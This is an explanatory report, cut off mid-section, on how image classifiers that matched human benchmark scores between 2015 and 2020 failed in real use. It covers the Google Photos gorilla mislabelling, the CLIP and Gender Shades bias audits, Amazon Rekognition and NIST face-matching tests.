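# Image recognition failures in real use, 2015 to 2020, while benchmark scores matched or beat humans

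## What human-level scores meant in these years

Image recognition is the use of computer programs to identify what a picture shows. The basic tool is a classifier, which assigns an image one or more labels ("school bus", "pneumonia"), usually with a confidence score for each. In the second half of the 2010s, almost every leading classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a large mathematical function that gets its settings from examples instead of hand-written rules. In February 2015, a CNN scored below the human error rate on the field's best-known test, and by the end of 2017 research groups had reported programs that matched specialists on skin lesions, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Over the same period, products and research models built with the same methods failed in ways no person would. Google Photos, a photo app, labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015,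 and a pneumonia model examined by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York could tell which hospital an X-ray came from.

### How a classifier is trained and graded

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) explained how a CNN is trained to doctors unfamiliar with the method. The network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and had 22 million adjustable parameters, which start at random values. During training, the network computes a grade for an image, and the training program compares it with the doctors' grade and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that image. The program repeats this for every other image, many times over. No one specifies what haemorrhages look like, and the paper said only that the network "likely learns to recognize them". The procedure doesn't specify which features of the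 image the network should use, so it can come to rely on anything in the pixels that lowers the error.

A model with millions of parameters can fit its training images closely, so a good score on those images is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some labelled images back from training. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, did this in the standard way with a public collection of chest X-rays. They divided the patients at random, trained on 98,637 images, used another 6,351 to choose between versions of the model, and kept 420 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one group, because overlap could have inflated the score. The random division makes the test fair, but it also means that the training and test images come from the same place, with the same machines and labelling method.

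A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images that many groups use to compare their models. In this report, benchmark parity means that a model's score on such a set equals or exceeds the score measured for humans.

### ImageNet and the 5% line

Most talk of human-level vision went back to a 1,000-category portion of ImageNet used in a yearly competition from 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, put its size at about 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images, each with one correct label. They gathered the test images separately from the training images but used the same web searches and crowd-worker checks. The competition measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the five categories the classifier named. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, according to the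 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Russakovsky and colleagues estimated human error at 5.1%. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25% and the competition was largely over.

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute, with the full list of categories on screen and 13 example pictures beside each. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking a category that was on the list. So "human level" could have been 5% or 12%, depending on how much the annotator had practised. With 1,500 images, the sampling error on the lower figure is about one percentage point either way, several times the 0.16 points by which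 He and colleagues beat it. These problems make "human level" an imprecise phrase, but they matter little for the trend, because the models' error rates were soon well under 5%.

The human annotator and the model also made different mistakes, despite having similar error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the errors of their better annotator with those of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same 1,500 images. The annotator's error rate was 5.1% and GoogLeNet's was 6.8%. Confusions between closely related kinds, such as breeds of dog (the list has 120), made up 37% of the annotator's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Of GoogLeNet's errors, 21% involved small or thin objects, 13% involved photographs with colour filters, and 6% involved drawings, toys and statues. None of the annotator's errors occurred because an object was small or thin, or because it was a toy or a drawing.

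An average can also hide large differences between categories. The model of He and colleagues made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories but failed on 49% of the letter openers. The error rate within one part of the data, such as an object category, a skin type or a kind of patient, is called the subgroup error, and it cannot be calculated from a single headline score. He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily.

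### The expert-level claims, 2014 to 2017

The claim had come slightly earlier for faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, and the task is to decide whether two of them show the same person. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014) reported 98.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for humans. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reported 99.63% with a CNN built at Google.

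Medical studies need other measures because missing a cancer does different harm from alarming a healthy patient. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. A classifier returns a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive result. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the curve that plots this trade-off) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

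*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) compared a CNN with at least 21 dermatologists on each of three tasks, using photographs of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For each lesion, the dermatologists said whether they would treat or biopsy it or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on every task, and most of the dermatologists fell below its curve. However, the test images were cleaner than those a clinic would produce, because the researchers had removed blurry and distant shots from the test set, though not from the training set. They wrote that the method still needed evaluation in a real clinical setting.

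CheXNet made the boldest claim, pneumonia detection "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists", and its comparison is the hardest to interpret. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.435. Four radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of them beat the model with 0.442. Rajpurkar and colleagues had no laboratory results or follow-up to establish which readings were correct, so they scored the model and each radiologist against the other readers' labels. F1 therefore measured agreement with other readers, and the radiologists did not agree much with one another.

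The eye-disease study had the strongest design. Gulshan and colleagues used the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer for each image. Their network reached an AUC of 0.991 on photographs from EyePACS, an American screening programme that had also supplied training images.

All of these results are now dated. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that the best model they tested ranked the original ImageNet label first for 91.3% of images, although about 12% of those labels are wrong. They also report that vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text and can assign labels they were not specifically trained to assign, now routinely match or exceed untrained crowd workers at labelling images.

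### Inside and outside the source

An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training images, as with CheXNet's 420 X-rays and the EyePACS photographs. An external test uses images from a source that supplied no training images. Gulshan and colleagues also ran an external test, using a public set of photographs from three French hospitals after training on American and Indian ones. The AUC was 0.990, practically the same as on the EyePACS photographs. The model stayed accurate on images from a new country, so it would be wrong to assume that every parity score of the period would have collapsed on new data. But the French set was an easy test, because all but 3 of its 1,748 photographs were clear enough to grade, while a quarter of the development images that the team had checked for quality were not.

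A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, such as a change in camera, patients or weather. Some shifts are harmless. Harmful ones often cause errors because the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training and test images but is not what the label describes, so it can fail elsewhere. A shortcut in the scene around the object is called a background cue. Russakovsky and colleagues had already seen signs of this in ImageNet in 2014. By their best-case estimate, models at the time named very large things such as boathouses and mosques correctly 96.4% of the time but drew a correct box around them only 73.4% of the time. They attributed the gap to the distinctive backgrounds such things tend to appear against, which help with naming but not with drawing the box.

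Shortcuts can also come from a confounder, a third factor linked both to how an image looks and to its label. For example, two clinics might pool their photographs. One has an old, grainy camera and mostly sick patients, while the other has a new camera and mostly healthy patients. The clinic is the confounder, and grain now predicts disease in the pooled photographs. A network that detects grain will therefore lower its training error, just as one that detects lesions will.

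A test on images from the same two clinics cannot reveal that a model is using grain to predict disease. A random split puts grainy photographs in the training and test sets in about the same proportion, so grain predicts disease about equally well in both, which inflates the score. A larger test set from those clinics would only measure the inflated score more precisely. The problem appears at a third clinic, where an old camera takes grainy photographs of healthy people.

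### The same test among fewer sick people

A shift in prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition, does damage even when the model reads every image as well as before. Study collections often contain far more disease than the people a screening programme would see. Of the images that Gulshan and colleagues used for development, 28.1% showed disease serious enough for referral, because the team had deliberately included extra abnormal ones. The figure was 7.8% in their American test set, to which they added no extra abnormal images. In one of the comparisons with dermatologists, 65 of 135 lesions were malignant.

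Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, close to one of the settings that Gulshan and colleagues reported, and apply it to 10,000 people. If 28% have the disease, there are 2,800 cases, and the test flags 2,520 of them. It also flags 2% of the 7,200 healthy people, which is 144 false alarms. Now let the prevalence fall and change nothing else:

| Prevalence | Cases | Cases flagged | False alarms | False alarms per 100 cases flagged |
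|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2,800 | 2,520 | 144 | 6 |
| 8% | 800 | 720 | 184 | 26 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 220 |

In general, with prevalence $p$,

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{cases flagged}} = \frac{(1-\text{specificity})\,(1-p)}{\text{sensitivity}\times p}.$$

About 95 in 100 alarms are correct at 28% prevalence, but only about 31 in 100 are at 1%. The AUC is the same in all three rows because it compares cases with non-cases and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. A clinic could therefore buy a model with an accurately reported AUC of 0.99 and find that most of its alarms were false. The table also makes the favorable assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In practice they may change too, for instance if the new patients have milder disease that is harder to see.

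### What parity licensed

On statistical grounds alone, a score that matched human performance implied only that the model's average error should be about the same on more images gathered in the same way. Expecting similar results on a stranger's phone or in another country's hospitals required a further assumption, that the cues the model relied on still went with the right label there. People make this assumption about human experts almost without noticing. A radiologist who reads films well in one hospital will probably read them well in the next, because the skill is known to transfer. The terms "human-level" and "radiologist-level" encouraged readers to assume the same of a CNN, but an internal test, however large, provided no evidence on whether they were right. That evidence had to come from real use or from experiments that deliberately changed the source of the images.

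## Google Photos labels Black people as gorillas, 2015

In May 2015, three months after He and colleagues reported a lower error rate than the human one on ImageNet, Google launched Google Photos, an app that stores photographs and sorts them by what they show. The photographs were taken on all kinds of phones and in all kinds of lighting, and no one at Google checked the labels before users saw them. Within weeks, the app labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas".

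### The discovery and the two fixes

On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had put a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert in an album labeled "Gorillas", according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had recognized his brother's graduation. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter, where the other albums had sensible labels such as airplanes, skyscrapers and bikes, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. He added in another tweet that only his photos with this friend had received the "Gorillas" label.

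Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, answered in about two hours and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. His team issued a fix within hours, but it did not work, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), so Google stopped tagging any photo "gorilla". Zunger confirmed on 30 June that the label was gone from the app's database, according to *Google dev apologizes after photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015). A spokeswoman said that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

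After Google removed the gorilla label, Google Photos still did not identify the two people as human, according to Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015).

Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had made a similar mistake in May. Its new auto-tagging feature used CNNs, and most of its tags were correct (Griffin, 2015, *Flickr's auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*). But it tagged a picture of a Black man "ape" and "animal", a picture of a white woman "ape", and the gate of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". Flickr promised a fix and told users that its algorithm would learn from each wrong tag they deleted. That method can work for a motorbike tagged as a bicycle, but with a slur, someone has to see the insult before the system can learn from it.

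### Who explained it, and how

Google seems never to have published a technical account of the error. The explanations come from Zunger's tweets that week and from two former employees who spoke to a newspaper eight years later.

Zunger blamed the difficulty of finding faces. In tweets quoted in The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), he wrote that recognition can fail when something obscures the face, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He said the software had once tagged people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. In another tweet, quoted in Colorlines' *ICYMI* (2015), he said the software had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals. By his account, the app had a general weakness with faces, and in Alciné's case it happened to produce a word with a racist history. But his remark about dogs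 and seals also suggests that someone at Google had noticed the mistakes on white faces and dealt with them before those on Black faces.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said that Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training collection and had asked too few employees to test the feature before launch, which might explain the error, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). African Americans made up 2% of Google's workforce in 2015, so the make-up of a test group would have mattered as well as its size. If Google had picked 20 testers at random from its staff, the chance that none was African American would have been about 67% ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). With 100 testers, it would still have been 13%.

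A shortage of photos of a group can cause this kind of error because training reduces the total error across all images, so a group that appears in few of them has little influence on the result. If nearly all the people in the collection have light skin, a dark face may predict the label "gorilla" quite well in that collection. The model could then use this as a shortcut, which an internal test would miss. Nobody outside Google has been able to check whether the 2015 model worked this way.

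The two accounts are compatible, because a partly hidden, poorly lit face gives any classifier less information, and a classifier that has seen few dark-skinned people will guess worse from what is left. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, suggested that the people who labelled the training images might also have used racist tropes, and pointed out that the precise causes can't be identified without an independent audit. Alciné tweeted that he understood how such a thing happens and that his problem was with why it happens.

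### Eight years without gorillas

Removing the label, which Zunger had described as a first step, was the part of the plan that lasted. The longer-term work was to cover better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of words to be careful about in photos of people.

Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of the app on 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app easily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans worked well, and the app also found capuchin and colobus monkeys when the search left out the word "monkey". This pattern suggests that Google had blocked specific words, since a model that could not tell primates from people would have had trouble with orangutans too. A Google spokesperson confirmed the block.

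The New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, and found that the gap had widened.

| Search term in Google Photos | 2018 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | nothing | nothing |
| Chimpanzee | nothing | nothing |
| Monkey | nothing | nothing |
| Baboon | found | nothing |
| Orangutan | found | nothing |
| Lemur | not reported | found |

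A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The failed searches alone would not have proved this, because there were so few pictures of each animal that the app could have simply missed them. Apple's photo app gave nearly the same results. It found other animals but no primates except lemurs, and a search for "gorilla" only brought up pictures with the word printed in them, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Its block may go back several years. *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, described an iPhone that could find cars, cats and trees but not monkeys.

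Margaret Mitchell joined Google after the incident, co-founded its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team. She defended the block, telling The New York Times that people seldom need an app to label a gorilla and that a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She supported removing the label "at least for a while". Alciné was dismayed to learn that the problem remained and said, "I'm going to forever have no faith in this A.I." Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, guessed that Google's and Apple's software could by then tell primates from people but that the companies didn't want to risk their reputations. He still thought it important to solve the problem and asked, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?"

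Mitchell makes a good argument for keeping the label off, but it is a poor reason to leave the public unable to tell whether the model had improved. Google could have kept the block and still published how often its newer models confused people with animals, broken down by skin type. Marconi said the company had diversified its image collections, but the block kept users from seeing the results.

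Ordóñez's worry about other scenarios had some basis. Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, a person who had worked at the company told The New York Times. Google caught this error in testing, as it had failed to do with Google Photos in 2015, and fixed it before customers had the product.

Blocking a word also leaves related words in use. Kayser-Bril described an iPhone that put pictures of Black people under "Animal". The iPhone's labelling was generally erratic, and a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said that it had filed her children under "Animal" too. In a small test of cartoon characters, darkening the skin led Google's online image-labelling service to label most of the characters as animals. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien reported that a search for "dog" on an iPhone returned a black-and-white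 portrait of Damien's Ghanaian grandmother. The portrait was one of many images of her in the library, and Damien had edited it to bring out her dark skin. Damien could find no way to report the mistake, so the portrait would keep appearing in searches for "dog" unless it was deleted.

The 2023 test seems to be the last published test of how these apps handle primates, and Google has since changed its photo search. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024) announced searches in everyday language and early access to Ask Photos, a conversational search tool built on Google's Gemini models. Some users complained that Ask Photos struggled to find a monkey at the zoo (Shah, 2026, *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*), but they had many other complaints about the tool, so the cause could be a block or just poor search. Google still seems to block some words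 in Photos. In August 2026, a user found that searches for "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the same sort of pictures (Android Authority, 2026, *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures*). It is not publicly known whether the app would now label a gorilla correctly or a person wrongly.

### One in a billion, several times a day

Mitchell also made a point about numbers. With billions of people using Google's services, she said, even a glitch that affects one user in a billion will surface. The same reasoning applies to photos. If an app labels $N$ photos and makes a particular mistake on each with probability $p$, the expected number of mistakes is $Np$. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

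$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

Shah put Google Photos' audience at more than 1.5 billion people a month. If each of them added two photos a day, the total would be 3 billion photos a day. If the app labeled a person as a gorilla once in every billion photos, it would make the mistake about three times a day, or roughly 1,100 times a year. The chance of at least one case on any given day would be 95%.

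Ordinary test sets are too small to detect an error this rare. If a model never made the mistake on ImageNet's 100,000 test images, that would show only that its rate of making it was probably below about 3 in 100,000, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after a test of $n$ images with no failures. At 3 billion photos a day, a rate at that limit would still produce 90,000 cases daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about 3 billion labelled images with no failures.

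The one-in-a-billion figure is only an illustration. Google has not published the real rate, which could have been far higher in 2015. Flickr's users found their examples within days or weeks of that feature's launch. The errors also aren't independent. Alciné's app put a whole series of photos under the same wrong label, presumably because they showed the same faces in the same lighting. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it concentrates them on fewer people, who are insulted repeatedly. It also means that a test group without anyone like Alciné and his friend might have seen no errors, however many photos it uploaded.

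### Errors that cost more than others

Even if a benchmark caught the mistake, the score would barely change. ImageNet scoring treats mistaking one terrier for another the same as labeling a person a gorilla. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 10,000 photos. The first confuses dog breeds 500 times and makes no other mistakes. The second confuses dog breeds 498 times and labels one Black person a gorilla. The second scores better, with 499 errors to the first's 500, although no company would want to release it.

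The top-5 rule makes this worse, because a classifier could give a photo of a person both the right label and "gorilla" and still be marked correct. ImageNet's competition categories hardly tested for this error anyway. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) had to add "people" and "face" to the 1,000 categories to use them on human faces. The list already contained 18 kinds of monkey and ape.

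One remedy is to weight each kind of mistake by its severity instead of counting all errors equally. Someone has to choose the weights, and a model can learn them only if its training reflects them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind these classifiers, told WNYC that people would have to tell the machine why specific mistakes were wrong, and that this would take thousands or millions of examples.

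Weights can also be applied after training, to decide when the app shows a label. Suppose that a correct "gorilla" label is worth $B$ to the user, a wrong one on a person does harm $H$, and the model's probability that the label is right is $p$. Showing the label is worthwhile on average only if $pB > (1-p)H$, that is, if

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

Mitchell's argument can be put in numbers. If the harm of a wrong "gorilla" label is a million times the benefit of a correct one, the model has to be 99.9999% sure before applying it. Confidence scores are rarely reliable at that level, and checking them would take millions of photos that the model had labelled "gorilla". Blocking the word amounts to setting the confidence threshold at 100%.

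Google has used a milder fix for another label. In 2020, the research group AlgorithmWatch found that Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", but a "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. Google apologized and, according to Kayser-Bril, now shows "gun" only when the software is highly certain. This threshold reduces wrong "gun" labels for everyone, but it may not remove the difference in how the software labels objects in dark and light hands.

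### The audit of CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI published the kind of measurement that is missing for Google Photos, for its own vision-language model, CLIP. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. Anyone can therefore make a classifier by typing in labels, and CLIP picks the label that best fits each picture. It often rivalled models trained for a specific benchmark without having trained on that benchmark's images.

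Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, tested the CLIP model on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. For each picture, CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels. Fourteen combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all faces and 14.4% of Black faces. The next highest rate was 7.6%, for Indian faces, followed by 5.5% for white faces. The rate for East Asian faces was zero.

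CLIP gave the crime labels to men more often than to women, and to 24.9% of white faces, 24.4% of Indian faces and 16.4% of Black faces, so it did not treat Black faces worst on every measure. The gap in non-human labels, which matches the 2015 incident, is too large to be chance. The confidence interval for Black faces ran from 12.6% to 16.4%, and every other group was below 8%.

Young people had received the offensive labels most often, so Agarwal and colleagues then added "child" to the list as a twenty-second option. Among people aged 10 to 19, the share given a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. The model and the pictures were the same in both runs. Because CLIP had to pick a label from the list, a face that matched none of the human labels well could get an animal or crime label.

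For the same reason, 14.4% is not an estimate of how often a product built on CLIP would insult people. The researchers deliberately included offensive labels to see which people CLIP would apply them to. The experiment also shows why Google's fix is hard to repeat with a model like CLIP. Google could delete a word from its app's vocabulary, but each developer using CLIP writes their own list of labels and may leave out "child" without thinking about it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that calling a model "better" because of its higher accuracy could be dangerously inaccurate.

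### Later models and larger collections

Benchmark scores and the amount of training data both kept rising after 2021. Researchers have since tested whether either increase removed the problem.

Hazirbas and colleagues at Meta compared CLIP with BLIP-2, a later model with better benchmark scores. They used videos of 5,567 people from seven countries, cropped to the face, and counted a result as harmful if most of the model's top five labels came from a list of monkeys, apes, pig and cockroach. CLIP produced harmful results for 72.9% of the people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The rates fell for both groups, but proportionally more for people with the lightest skin. The researchers stressed that the ratio between the two rates had doubled, from about three to about seven, though the gap narrowed from 51 percentage points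 to 38.

These rates are very high partly because the study offered the models two labels for a human face, 18 for other primates and hundreds for things that were neither. The comparison between skin tones is more informative than the totals. Face masks sharply reduced the harmful labels for every model tested. They should have increased them if obscured faces were the main cause, as in Zunger's explanation. This suggests that these models were reacting to visible features such as the mouth and nose. The models are of a later generation than Google's 2015 model, so the result does not prove Zunger wrong about the original error. Errors also clustered on individuals, as in Alciné's albums, with 245 people getting harmful labels in every one of their videos.

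*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web with one trained on 2 billion. On a set of portraits, the share of Black women's faces for which "criminal" was the top label rose from 21.2% with the smaller dataset to 41.3% with the larger one. The average probability that the model gave to "human being" fell by about half. The comparison covered only two models, and their training data also came from different web pages. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that a large enough collection would fix the shortage that Google's former employees described. A bigger collection can contain more photos of Black people and also more captions that link them with crime.

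Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined the smaller of those two collections directly. They used software to find and label about 200 million people in it. Men, and people whom the software classed as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related and negative content more often than expected. They also found that a simple count of how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. They did not report an equivalent figure for race, which is harder to label. Two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more than they agreed with the software. Even so, the study is the best evidence so far that models get much of this bias from their training data.

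*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four CLIP-type models with 374 words and found that reducing gender bias could significantly increase racial bias. It also found associations that a test limited to animals and crime would have missed. For example, one model linked "homemaker" with Indian women far more than with other women. A model can therefore pass a test for the 2015 error and still have biases that nobody has tested for.

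By 2026, companies were also using image models to catch racist pictures, and these models have trouble with images that blur the line between people and animals. *AnimalFarm* (2026) took hateful caricatures that Q16, a detector built on CLIP, had correctly flagged, and replaced the people with non-human characters while keeping the stereotyped features. Q16 then classified the selected images as harmless. CLIP still responded to the stereotypes, so the information was available to the detector. But Q16 responded much less to those features once the figure was no longer human.

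## Commercial recognition services tested by skin type and by country

Google never published how often its photo app mislabelled people of different skin types, and outsiders could not easily test the app because it sorted only a user's own pictures. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and other companies sold recognition services that were easier to test. A developer sends an image to the company's servers and gets labels back, so a researcher who has pictures with known answers can score the service without the company's help. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tested these services on faces and household objects, and reported the errors for each group of people as well as the average.

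### A balanced set of faces

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested services that label a face as male or female, a task where random guessing is right about half the time. They first checked who was in the existing benchmarks. Labeled Faces in the Wild, on which programs had passed the human score in 2014, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white by an earlier estimate. IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4% (22 people) were women with darker skin.

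Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and where most people have skin towards either the lighter or the darker end of the range. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which divides skin into six types from lightest to darkest. The researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, because judging the exact type from a photograph is error-prone. The set was 21.3% darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men. Official portraits are fairly easy to classify because the sitters cooperate and mostly face the camera.

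In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the share of each group that each service labelled with the wrong sex. The last column comes from a repeat of the test in August 2018, which added two companies.

| Service | All faces, 2017 | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
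|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | – | – | – | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | – | – | – | – | 31.4% |

Darker women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors. A breakdown by skin type or sex alone would have hidden how concentrated the errors were. Face++ misclassified more than a third of darker women but almost no darker men, so dark skin alone can't explain its errors. Buolamwini (2019) told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that the error rate for women reached 47% in some of the darker skin types, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

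Country is a confounder in this design, because nearly all the darker faces come from African parliaments and nearly all the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, whose portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked for this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of comparable resolution and the members included both groups. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker South African women and made no mistakes on the other South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women. But if the service had been as inaccurate on them as on the darker women, the chance of it making no errors would have been under one in a thousand ($0.762^{27} \approx 0.00065$), so image quality can't explain the whole gap.

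They were more cautious about the cause, and suggested only that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training images. None of the companies said what those images were.

### The repeat test and Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy had also improved. Such a quick improvement makes it hard to argue that the gap was a fixed limit of cameras or lighting. However, the companies could have tuned their services to this test, since the first audit's paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites. A low error rate on these 1,270 faces in 2018 was therefore weaker evidence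 about other faces than it would have been in 2017.

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did about as badly on darker-skinned women in 2018 as the three companies it did cover had done in 2017. This fits the idea that publicly naming companies pushes them to fix their products. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start.

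Police were already using Amazon's service, Rekognition. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded to the audit in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that the audit had tested the wrong feature. He said that labelling a face as male or female is facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which compares one face with another and relies on different technology and training data. Wood also complained that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In a separate matching test, Amazon compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images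 and got no false matches at a 99% threshold.

*Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, also objected that the audit ignored confidence levels, but accepted that some systems were less accurate on darker and female faces.

Buolamwini replied that all software that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She pointed out that some customers stay on old versions, that many keep the default settings, and that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Amazon had also said too little about its test images for anyone to assess its result. One Amazon customer, the Washington County Sheriff's Office, supported her argument about thresholds when it told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later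 added that it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. A group of 26 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, then called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

Wood was right that a sex classifier's errors don't measure face matching, but the argument about thresholds is weaker. Requiring 99% confidence only withholds the less confident answers; it doesn't make the classifier more accurate on difficult faces. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women, so a strict threshold would have replaced many of the wrong answers about darker women with no answer. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of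 the test, counting only answers given with more than 99% confidence, while the repeat audit measured 17.0%. A fair report would give both the error rate at the chosen threshold and the share of each group that got no answer.

### Face matching

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tested face matching in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, run on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Developers submitted the algorithms as prototypes. AWS said that it could not supply Rekognition in that form because the service runs only inside Amazon's cloud.

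A matching algorithm has no list of people built into it. It converts each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold $T$, the system declares a match. A false positive joins two different people, and a false negative fails to join two photos of the same person. Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody, so the false positive rate for a group $g$ is

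$$\text{FPR}_g(T) = P(\text{score} \ge T \mid \text{two different people from } g).$$

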